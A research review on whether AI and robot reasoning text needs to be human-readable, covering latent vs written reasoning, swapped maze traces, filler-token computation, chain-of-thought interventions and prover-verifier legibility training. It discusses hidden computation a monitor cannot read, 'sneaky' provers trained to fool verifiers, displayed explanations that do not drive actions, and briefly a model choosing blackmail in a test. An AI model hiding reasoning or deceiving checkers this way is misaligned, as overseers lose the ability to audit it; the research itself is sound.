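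Results from other systems are inconclusive. Most published systems with other kinds of memory succeeded in at most 8% of Press Button cases, whereas WLA-0, an earlier system with a written record, succeeded in 74%, but these systems differ in many other ways. MemoryWAM, a larger model that remembers recent images and compressed tokens, reached 81.5% on RMBench. If this is the average for the same four tasks, MemoryWAM must have succeeded in at least 26% of Press Button cases, even with perfect scores on the other three, compared with 7.7% for the policy without a record.

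RoboMME, another benchmark in the same study, is a fairer test of what a written record adds, because every policy, including the one without reasoning, could consult up to 32 earlier images. Its counting tasks require the robot to repeat an action a set number of times or to count events. The policy without reasoning succeeded in 79.0% of cases, the one with explicit reasoning in 86.7%, and the one with masked reasoning in 89.5%. The robot could evidently do much of the counting from past images, without any text. The differences between the policies are rough, because there were only 200 cases and the researchers reported each policy at the best of three values of λ. At the lowest value, the explicit policy scored 73.0% and the policy without reasoning scored 74.5%.

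A readable record can also be wrong about what the robot did. In Press Button, the record had the right number of entries in 99.7% of episodes, but the masked policy completed the task in only 74.3%. In about a quarter of episodes, the record matched the instruction even though the robot had pressed a button too many or too few times. Each entry names the subtask the robot attempted, not its outcome, so someone who read only the record would think these episodes had gone well.

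### Does the training text have to be readable?

The masked policy's results on LIBERO-Plus and in driving show that learning to write about a scene can improve a robot's actions, but not that the writing must make sense to people. The reasoning text specifies which objects matter, where they are and what should happen next. A code that people couldn't read might train the backbone equally well if it carried the same information, but none of the robot studies here compared the two.

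Ordinary language may still work better than a code here, because the backbones, unlike the small TextCraft networks, had already learned how people describe objects and actions. Results from the household robot support this indirectly. When Black and colleagues trained the model without web data, such as captioned images and questions about pictures, its choice of subtasks made the robot significantly less successful. But web data also teaches a model to recognise objects, which would help however it expressed its subtasks.

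Words are probably not the only useful target. Lu, You and colleagues point to a similar result from Fast-WAM, a robot model that learned to predict future video but remained competitive when it acted without making the prediction. People can also look at a predicted video, though, so we can't tell from this result how well unreadable targets would work.

### Plans made of vectors

Several systems replace written reasoning with latent reasoning to save time. LaRA-VLA first trains on written and visual reasoning, then gradually replaces it with latent vectors. Fast-ThinkAct learns its latent plans from a teacher model that reasons in text, and trains a verbaliser to turn the plans back into words. In both, readable reasoning helps train the model, but the robot acts on latent reasoning that people can't read directly.

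Lei and Shan (2026), in *Think Less, Act Early*, did without written reasoning altogether. Their model, AVA-VLA, keeps a latent vector z that summarises its reasoning so far. Before each action, it updates the vector several times:

z_new = z + Δz

A small network controls each update. A second network estimates whether the vector is good enough to act on and ends the reasoning when its confidence exceeds 0.55. On average, the model made 2.3 of a possible five updates. Making all five every time increased the delay from 145 to 312 ms without improving the success rate.

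The model first learned to imitate demonstrations and then practised by reinforcement learning. The reward for each update was

r = r_task − λ₁H − λ₂‖z_new − z‖²

where r_task reflects success on the task and H is the entropy of the choice of update, which is high when the choice is very random. The last term discourages large jumps. Nothing in this reward requires the vector to correspond to a sentence or to anything a person would recognise.

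Lei and Shan compared this model with written reasoning and with no reasoning on LIBERO, and held the two reasoning methods to nearly the same time limit:

| Method | Mean time per decision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 92 ms | 91.2% |
| Written reasoning, cut short | 143 ms | 78.8% |
| Latent reasoning | 144 ms | 98.3% |

The time limit puts text at a severe disadvantage. In another of their measurements, a model with full-length explicit reasoning took 892 ms, about six times the 150 ms limit. The version in the table had to stop writing early, and a robot that acts on an unfinished plan may well do worse than one without a plan. The comparison is useful for building a robot that must respond within 150 ms, but it doesn't show that vectors are better than words when the model has time to finish.

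The study by Lu, You and colleagues suggests that written reasoning does much less harm when it is complete. Their explicit policy wrote out its reasoning in full, took 495 ms per decision and succeeded in 98.1% of the standard LIBERO cases. That is close to the 98.3% for latent reasoning, although the two studies built on different models. The low score for written reasoning in the table therefore probably comes from cutting the text short.

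The gain over no reasoning also depends on the baseline. AVA-VLA builds on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate reasoning stage. When each was trained as a single policy for all the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.8% of cases, 1.5 points fewer than AVA-VLA. Lei and Shan also tested AVA-VLA without its latent reasoning (95.8%) and with latent reasoning but no reinforcement learning (96.6%). Both figures are at least 4.6 points above the 91.2% in the table.

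Latent vectors alone thus brought no improvement over OpenVLA-OFT. The best result also required reinforcement learning, with about 1.2 million steps of practice. A fair test of words against vectors would give a model with written reasoning the same practice and enough time to finish its text. Still, AVA-VLA shows that a robot can reach one of the highest scores on LIBERO with reasoning that was never readable. But LIBERO is a weak test of what reasoning adds, because several models score above 95% without it.

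### A displayed plan may be a by-product

A developer could show people a plan from any of the policies that Lu, You and colleagues trained on reasoning. This includes the masked policy, which can drive a car or perform a LIBERO task without writing anything. For the examples in their paper, the researchers had it write its reasoning after it had computed each action, which left the actions unchanged.

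If such a car displays "Slow down for the red straight traffic light ahead" and brakes, a passenger would naturally take the sentence as the reason. With the explicit policy, the sentence is an input to the decision, so changing it could change what the car does, whereas the masked policy would brake in exactly the same way if someone deleted the sentence or replaced it with "speed up". The two policies have almost the same overall score, and the passenger can't tell from the display which one the car is using.

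The sentence may still be informative, because the same backbone produces the text and supplies the representation behind the action. A model that has detected the red light will probably mention it and brake for it. Lu, You and colleagues suggest that text written after the action could help people interpret safety-critical systems, but they leave this to future work and don't measure how often the text and the action agree. Until someone measures this, the text is best treated as a second prediction from the same model about the same scene. It affects the robot's decisions only if the model stores it and reads it later, as in Press Button.

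## Language-model experiments with meaningless reasoning steps

The reasoning text in the robot experiments described the robot's surroundings, but in some language-model experiments, researchers train a model on reasoning that has nothing to do with its problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes. Models trained on the reasoning for other mazes did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and sometimes much better.

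### Mazes and a trace that a program can check

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid in which every cell is either free or a wall. The model receives the whole maze as text, with a start and a goal, and must produce a plan, which is a list of moves. A plan is correct if every move leads to a neighbouring free cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if the route isn't the shortest.

The reasoning traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet examined, and gives each cell n a score

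f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the number of steps from n to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the cell with the lowest score off the open list and closes it.
2. If this cell is the goal, it stops and follows the route back to the start.
3. Otherwise, it adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list, or updates their scores if it has found a shorter way to reach them.

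The trace has one line each time A* adds or closes a cell. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the line `create 1 4 c1 c2` records that A* added the cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start and at least two from the goal.

A program can check these traces because A* has exact rules, which is hardly possible for ordinary prose. The researchers' checker replays a trace line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if, for example, a line enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the model's plan. Trace validity is the share of correct plans that come with a valid trace.

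Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from random starting values, each on 500,000 mazes of one kind. Wilson mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model, have walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid and can contain loops.

### Another maze's reasoning

To make the swapped training set, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes. A maze kept its own correct plan but came with a trace from a different maze, with different walls, start and goal. They then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of the kind it had trained on:

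| Training data | Wilson mazes | Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct traces and plans | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped traces and correct plans | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. Their traces typically began at the wrong cell or ran into a wall.

The 3.4-point lead for swapped traces on the Wilson mazes is only about twice its standard error, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the lead could be due to chance. The 33-point lead on the Searchformer-style mazes is much more reliable, though it shrank to 22 points when the researchers retrained both models from different random starting values. The model trained on swapped traces also solved 95.4% of cave-like mazes that neither model had seen, compared with 62.1% for the other model.

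Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct plan through an invalid trace. This happened in 2% of correct plans on the Wilson mazes and 19% on the Searchformer-style ones, and it was more common on harder problems. In a separate test with Wilson mazes, 88% of traces were valid on mazes with traces of familiar length, compared with 52% on those with the longest traces.

It isn't clear why swapped traces helped so much on the Wilson mazes. The maze itself contains all the information needed to find the route, but a model trained without traces succeeded only 10% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the trace acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. Writing the trace may also let the network do more computation before it answers, or practice in writing traces may teach it how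 grids work. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Partial swaps and further training

The researchers also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes, replacing only some of the traces with traces from other mazes. Accuracy fell when they replaced a few traces, then rose as they replaced more. With every trace replaced, it matched or exceeded the accuracy with none replaced. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This is plausible, since a model trained on a mixture can't determine whether the trace it has just written is a good guide to the plan.

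They then gave the models practice with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. The dip disappeared:

| Traces swapped | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy after practice | Trace validity before | Trace validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
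| 50% | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |

Practice also improved the plans but made the traces less valid in one of the models that had learned only from correct traces. On Searchformer-style mazes, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all mazes it solved with a valid trace fell from 46% to 39%, so the model didn't just add new solutions with invalid traces to its old ones.

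This doesn't always happen. The equivalent model for Wilson mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6% while its trace validity stayed at 97% to 98%. But practice never made the fully swapped models' traces valid, even though those models reached 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on Searchformer-style ones.

### Dots instead of reasoning

Researchers have tested whether language models benefit from filler tokens, which are meaningless text such as a row of dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial language models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can use filler tokens on some artificial tasks. Brauer and colleagues explain that small transformers learned to do so only after special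 training on problems whose steps could run in parallel.

This limit has a theoretical reason. Each written step becomes an input to the next, so a longer trace allows a longer chain of calculations. A row of dots lets the network do more calculations in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* points out that a transformer with filler tokens stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, whereas written reasoning can let it solve problems outside that class.

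More recent models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer maths questions without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right without filler and 51% when a meaningless count such as "1 2 3" came before the answer.

Brauer and colleagues looked for hidden calculations in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, adding meaningless filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate results from the models' internal states at the filler tokens, using a language model to interpret the candidates. When they copied these states from one problem into another in the equations task, the answer changed 35% of the time, so the hidden calculations did affect the answer.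 However, the model gave the other problem's exact answer in only 6% of cases.

The benefit of filler varies greatly from task to task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with arithmetic. On multiplication, lists of animals or colours reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Filler never matched ordinary written reasoning on these tasks. Nobody has shown that swapped maze traces work the same way as dots.

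### The swap repeated with school arithmetic

The closest replication, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), included two of the maze researchers. The team trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems with up to 15 operations. In one problem, the model must work out how many organs a salt marsh contains, given the number of manatees and the organs in each. A correct trace defines the necessary quantities one by one and calculates each from earlier ones, and a program can check every step.

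| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A model that always answers zero would score about 15%, so the models trained on swapped traces had learned almost nothing useful about the longer problems. Their average of 81.7% comes mostly from short problems and hides this failure on the ones that need reasoning most. They also did slightly worse than the model trained without traces, which is very different from the maze result. Swapped traces evidently don't help in every task.

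The scrambled traces come closer to a test of readability. The researchers put the words and numbers of the opening sentences into random order, which kept all the names and values but left the sentences impossible for a person to follow. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not measurably reduce performance, but the rest of the trace was still in order. Heavier scrambling also destroys the order of the calculation, which the model may need as much as a person does. The study doesn't test a consistent code, which would hide the meaning from people but keep the order.

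Even when the model trained on correct traces answered correctly, its trace was invalid in 0.5% of cases with 15 operations and 31.6% with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no mistakes in grammar or arithmetic, so someone reading only the trace would not see an error. They failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, for example because a step used the wrong quantity.

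### From small models to pretrained ones

Like the TextCraft networks, these small models had learned no language before training. A pretrained model, however, may be able to use what it has already learned about the words in a trace. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by training the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Training data | Wilson mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
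|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces and plans | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces and correct plans | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those of the small models. Swapped traces did little harm on familiar mazes but brought no benefit over plans alone. On mazes with long corridors, however, correct traces were 23 points better than swapped ones. The researchers caution that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, in which case it may only have needed to learn the answer format.

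In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found that faulty reasoning did more damage. They put realistic mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into worked solutions to school maths problems and trained a pretrained model with a billion parameters to imitate those solutions. The model solved 43.6% of problems within two attempts after training on correct solutions, and 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. But in two of their three set-ups, the training examples also ended in a wrong answer, so the faulty steps can't account for the whole drop.

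Reinforcement learning then brought all the versions back to about 60%. When the researchers started with only eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums, the model reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that imitation mainly teaches the form of a solution, and that the model learns how to reason when it practises. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers can be better training material than correct human-written ones. The paper attributes this to the traces being more like the model's own writing, though they may also contain many sound steps.

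The maze experiments show that a network can learn to solve a problem well when trained on traces unrelated to it. They can't show how much a large model relies on its own reasoning, which it writes in a language it has already learned. Puduppully and colleagues make the same point about their arithmetic models and say that researchers must test the largest systems directly.

### Changing the reasoning of a trained model

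Some experiments alter a model's reasoning partway and check whether its answer changes. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that writes its reasoning before it decides. They replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the camera image the same. The model's F1 score for navigation, which penalises both wrong commands and missed ones, fell from 72.1% to 11.8%.

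In both driving and robot manipulation, models trained to decide first and explain afterwards did better than models that reasoned first or didn't reason at all. Changing the order also changed the training, so the improvement may not come only from preventing the reasoning text from influencing the decision.

When reasoning models solve maths problems, the effect of altering their reasoning depends on where the change is made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identifies the point in a trace after which the model's answer is settled. When the researchers corrupted numbers before this point at a rate of 20%, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs on a set of competition problems, compared with 95% when they did so after it. The later part of a trace often includes passages where the model seems to recheck its work, but these had little influence on the answer.

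*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a small version of the maze swap on already trained models. The researchers replaced single reasoning steps with text of the same length from other problems. Accuracy didn't measurably change when they replaced the steps they had judged to contribute least, but it fell by two percentage points when they replaced neighbouring steps. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark whose steps depend closely on each other, where replacing even the steps judged to contribute least lowered accuracy by nearly nine points.

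A model can also recover from a false step in its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models usually still reached the right answer, but they did react to the inserted text. One model, given a paragraph about the American Civil War during a number puzzle, wrote that it was off topic and returned to the puzzle. Unrelated paragraphs like this made the remaining reasoning at least 50% longer on average in every model.

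Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a reasoning trace without changing its meaning reduced accuracy more consistently than the other changes they tested. The paraphrased text contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked themselves less. A trace's style, as well as its meaning, can therefore affect the answer.

Small effects in these experiments don't prove that models don't use their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) notes that a model can often recover a lost step from the others, because reasoning traces are repetitive. Models can also easily ignore artificial edits. In *Thought Branches* (2025), handwritten sentences hardly changed how often a model chose blackmail in a test scenario. When the model instead generated alternatives to its own sentences,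 the blackmail rate fell by as much as 100% for some targets.

Large effects can mislead too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a model may simply copy an answer stated near the end of the trace, so corrupting that statement changes the result even if the earlier steps had no influence. Other researchers cut the trace short instead. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) defines the causal importance of reasoning as

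CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the length of the trace in tokens, p_k is the probability of the answer when the model sees only the first k tokens, and JS measures how far apart two probabilities are. The sum runs over every possible cut. *CRoS* (2026) objects that cutting a trace also removes information. When researchers rewarded models for a high score on such measures, the models wrote shorter and less informative reasoning.

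Despite these reservations, the experiments show that the reasoning text often influences a large model's answer, at least until the answer is settled. Training on swapped traces would not have taught the small maze models this dependence, because those traces contained nothing about the maze being solved.

### Why wrong subgoals ruined the TextCraft agent

The maze result seems to contradict the TextCraft experiment, where Lu and colleagues changed a quarter of the item names in the subgoals and the agent did worse than with no subgoals. The results probably differ because the TextCraft worker had to carry out its subgoals, so wrong ones used up its limited steps. The maze model doesn't have to carry out its trace. When it writes that it is closing a distant cell, it doesn't move there, and the whole maze is still in its input when it writes the plan.

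Two other explanations fit the results less well. The maze models recovered when every trace was wrong, but the TextCraft agent did even worse with every name changed than with a quarter changed. This makes it less likely that changing a quarter of the names did harm by mixing good subgoals with bad ones, as the U-shaped curve might suggest. Lack of practice with the wrong text doesn't explain the difference between the models and the agent, because Lu and colleagues used the same replacement names in training and testing.

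No published experiment appears to have isolated the role of execution. The two studies also differ in network size, task type and kind of error, since the TextCraft subgoals named wrong items for the right task and the maze traces belonged to the wrong task. The nearest evidence is the driving experiment by Lin and colleagues, which shows that wrong text does great damage when a decision depends on it. But the car didn't have to complete the steps in the text, and the model had learned to reason about the scene it was in.

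Researchers could test the explanation with two experiments. In TextCraft, they could keep the wrong names in the subgoals but make the completion test check for the original items. The wrong names would then work as a code for those items, and the agent should recover most of its lost success. In the mazes, they could require an agent with a limited number of moves to visit the cells that its trace closes. If execution is what matters, swapped traces should do far more harm than correct ones.

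## Experiments that enforce readable steps and measure the cost

Other experiments have required a model to keep its steps readable and measured how much performance it lost. The losses range from almost nothing to about 35 percentage points, depending on how the researchers enforced readability and who had to be able to read the steps.

### Rewarding a model for keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple method when it trained its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, that earned rewards only for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company added a reward for language consistency:

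reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If the target language is English and 180 of the 200 words are English, the model earns 0.9.

To measure how this reward affected performance, the company trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without it. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The test covered only one small model, and a count of words is a crude measure of readability, since a paragraph of English nonsense would earn the full reward.

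Training can favour mixing languages because it sometimes helps. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, followed one model through reinforcement learning and found that its mixed-language responses did better than its single-language responses to the same problems. They also blocked English words in another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, so that it had to answer Chinese prompts entirely in Chinese. This lowered its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by 5.6 percentage points, but raised its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, perhaps because the model reasoned better in Chinese on such problems.

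Li and colleagues also found that R1 mixed languages on 27% of Chinese problems and R1-Zero on only 11%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. They think the discrepancy may arise because they generated text by always choosing the most probable next token.

A reader who knows both languages can follow mixed-language reasoning, such as QwQ's frequent switches to English for technical terms like "polynomial long division". A language-consistency reward therefore makes reasoning readable to people who know only the target language, and how much it reduces performance depends on which language that is.

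### Later work on the choice of language

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive measurements in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles in 11 languages. A correct answer earned a reward, plus a bonus half as large if the model had reasoned in the required language. The required language was English in one version and the language of the prompt in the other.

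When the researchers had trained the model in the prompt's language and rewarded it for using that language, 95% of responses did so. Reasoning in English was more accurate by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or Chinese, and reached 6.6 points when the researchers trained a model on all 11 languages together. The study measures how much accuracy is lost by reasoning in a particular reader's language. It doesn't measure the effect of requiring readable reasoning, because both versions produce readable text and neither lets the model choose its language freely.

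These losses are smaller than many earlier ones, probably in part because the models had more practice. Earlier researchers often told a trained model to reason in another language without training it much to do so. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises that work as a trade-off in which people can audit more of the reasoning but accuracy falls, most in languages with little training data. Dobler and colleagues note that some of these drops reached double digits.

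Even training does not always keep the loss of accuracy small. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a reward of 1 for matching the prompt's language and 0 otherwise made the language of the reasoning more consistent but the reasoning less accurate, again mainly in languages with little data. The researchers got better results with a simpler method, starting each response with a short phrase in the desired language. The model then kept to that language in every case they tested except Swahili, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

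Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, improved consistency and accuracy together. Their model, M-Thinker, earned −1 if any of its reasoning or answer was in the wrong language. Otherwise it earned

R = R_accuracy × (1 + R_alignment)

where R_accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and R_alignment, between 0 and 1, measures how closely its intermediate results match those in its own English solution to the same problem. The model reached nearly 100% language consistency and outperformed its starting point on two multilingual maths benchmarks. But it also learned from about 20,000 examples that a stronger model had written, so the result doesn't show that the language requirement was free. It does show that other training can make up for the loss.

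### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A text in one language can still be impossible to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a more demanding standard. They call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, and they trained a large model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. The large model is the prover and the small one the verifier. Training went through several rounds:

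1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised in two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tried to write incorrect ones that did.
3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, went into the verifier's next training set, so that old tricks stopped working.

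V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ was zero or below, the prover received a reward of −1 whether or not the solution was correct. If V′ was above zero, the helpful prover received V′ for a correct solution and −V′ for an incorrect one, and the sneaky prover received the reverse.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also trained a prover only to get the right answer. This prover's solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Given 45 seconds per solution, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions from this method and from prover-verifier training. They made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions of the prover trained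 only for correctness as on less optimised ones. By the end of prover-verifier training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model.

Kirchner and colleagues found that their helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", but warn that their estimate may be too pessimistic, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They also could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

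The result also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, people became no better at judging its solutions. This last finding is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

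### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. They penalized the translator if it changed the solver's answer.

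| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Ordinary prover-verifier training lost 35 points, much more than in the original study. Kim and Lee suggest that their version may have done worse because the prover could not reason before writing the solution. They observed that the translated text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test it on people.

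Differences between existing models also suggest that accuracy and legibility can go together. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. They repeated this with progressively longer openings, and ranked 12 models by the weaker models' average success:

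| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |

Across all the models, higher accuracy went with slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and had the most useful reasoning, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The models differ in size and training, and the study didn't enforce legibility in any of them, so it can't show how enforcing it would affect accuracy.

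### A worker that understands only human commands

Designers can enforce readability in a hierarchical agent through the worker. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues trained an agent to reach a golden apple behind a gate in a simulated 3D world. To open the gate, the agent had to find an object of the right colour and place it on a sensor. In the two easy tasks, the only such object was right in front of the agent. In the two hard tasks, the agent had to explore and choose among several objects.

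The researchers first recorded pairs of people. In each pair, the Setter watched and typed instructions, and the Solver controlled the character. The worker learned to imitate the Solver's movements in response to the instructions, and the researchers then froze it so that it could not change.

The manager learned to issue commands to this frozen worker, with a new command every eight time steps. Its training minimised

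L = w₁L_imitation + w₂L_reward

The first term trained it to write what the Setter would have written, and the second trained it to choose commands that led to the apple. Each w is the weight of one term. An agent trained with only one term failed to learn any of the tasks in the time available.

The flat agent had the same network design and human data, but it chose movements directly. It was also trained to predict the Setter's instructions. It learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones, while the hierarchical agent learned both and was faster on the easy ones. Training on readable text was therefore not enough here, unlike in the robot study, where masked reasoning did as well as explicit reasoning. But the flat agent also had to explore one movement at a time, so its failure may reflect the lack of a hierarchy more than the lack of readable commands. A manager that sent latent vectors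 to its own worker would have been a closer comparison.

The commands were recognisable English. "Drop it" and "Move back" were more common in the hard tasks, where the manager seems to have used them to correct the worker's mistakes and to look around.

### How commands lose their ordinary meaning

Freezing the worker matters because a manager and worker that learn together can change what their commands mean. The agent's behaviour depends on both:

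π(a | s) = Σ_g π_manager(g | s) × π_worker(a | s, g)

The sum runs over all commands g. Suppose the manager starts to issue "blue key" whenever the red key is needed, and the worker learns to fetch the red key in response. If they also swap the meaning of "red key", every term in the sum keeps its value under a different label. The agent acts as before and earns the same reward, so the reward does not favor the ordinary meanings of the words. Over long training, small accidental shifts of this kind could turn English commands into a private code.

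Freezing the worker prevents the swap. If the manager outputs "blue key" to mean something else, the worker still goes for the blue key and the manager loses its reward. The manager could still learn to use a meaningless phrase that happens to make the worker do something useful, but imitating the Setter makes this less likely. A fixed completion test, like the one in TextCraft, can also preserve the meaning of subgoals while the manager and worker both learn.

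A language model that reads its own reasoning is more like a manager and worker that learn together, since the same network writes each step and later uses it. One commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes a phrase from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and suggests that the model's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. The commenter doubts the phrase is more efficient than English, so it may be a useless habit rather than a code.

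Illegible reasoning may also come from a faulty set-up. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports nonsensical phrases and random words in R1's reasoning. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a blogger repeated the test with R1 on a different hosting service. The share of traces with an illegibility score of 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.5%, and accuracy rose from 37% to 41%. The original researcher agreed that a faulty set-up had probably contaminated the first results.

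### Three kinds of cost

An agent with readable steps may succeed less often, act more slowly or require more human work to build. A design that reduces one of these drawbacks often worsens another.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks, and requiring it to reason in its operator's language lowers this by 4.1 percentage points, the largest average loss for any single model in the study by Dobler and colleagues. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would then fail 141 instead of 100, so the operator would get 41% more failures in exchange for reasoning they can read.

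Trading performance for readable reasoning is worthwhile if people who read the reasoning can prevent enough failures. They would have to prevent 41 of the 141 failures, or 29%, to restore the original success rate. This assumes that they could prevent none without the readable text and that they never interfere with a task that was going well. With the 20-point gap from prover-verifier training, failures rise from 200 to 400 per thousand, so readers would have to prevent half of the 400.

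Readable steps can slow an agent down even when it succeeds just as often. Robots that write out their reasoning first start moving later, and a translator has to write a second text after the first. More useful reasoning can be much longer. Roytburg and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-32B, whose reasoning was the second most useful to weaker models, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, wrote 686. Banning a model from mixing languages can also lengthen its text. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" is one token for QwQ, while either Chinese equivalent takes two.

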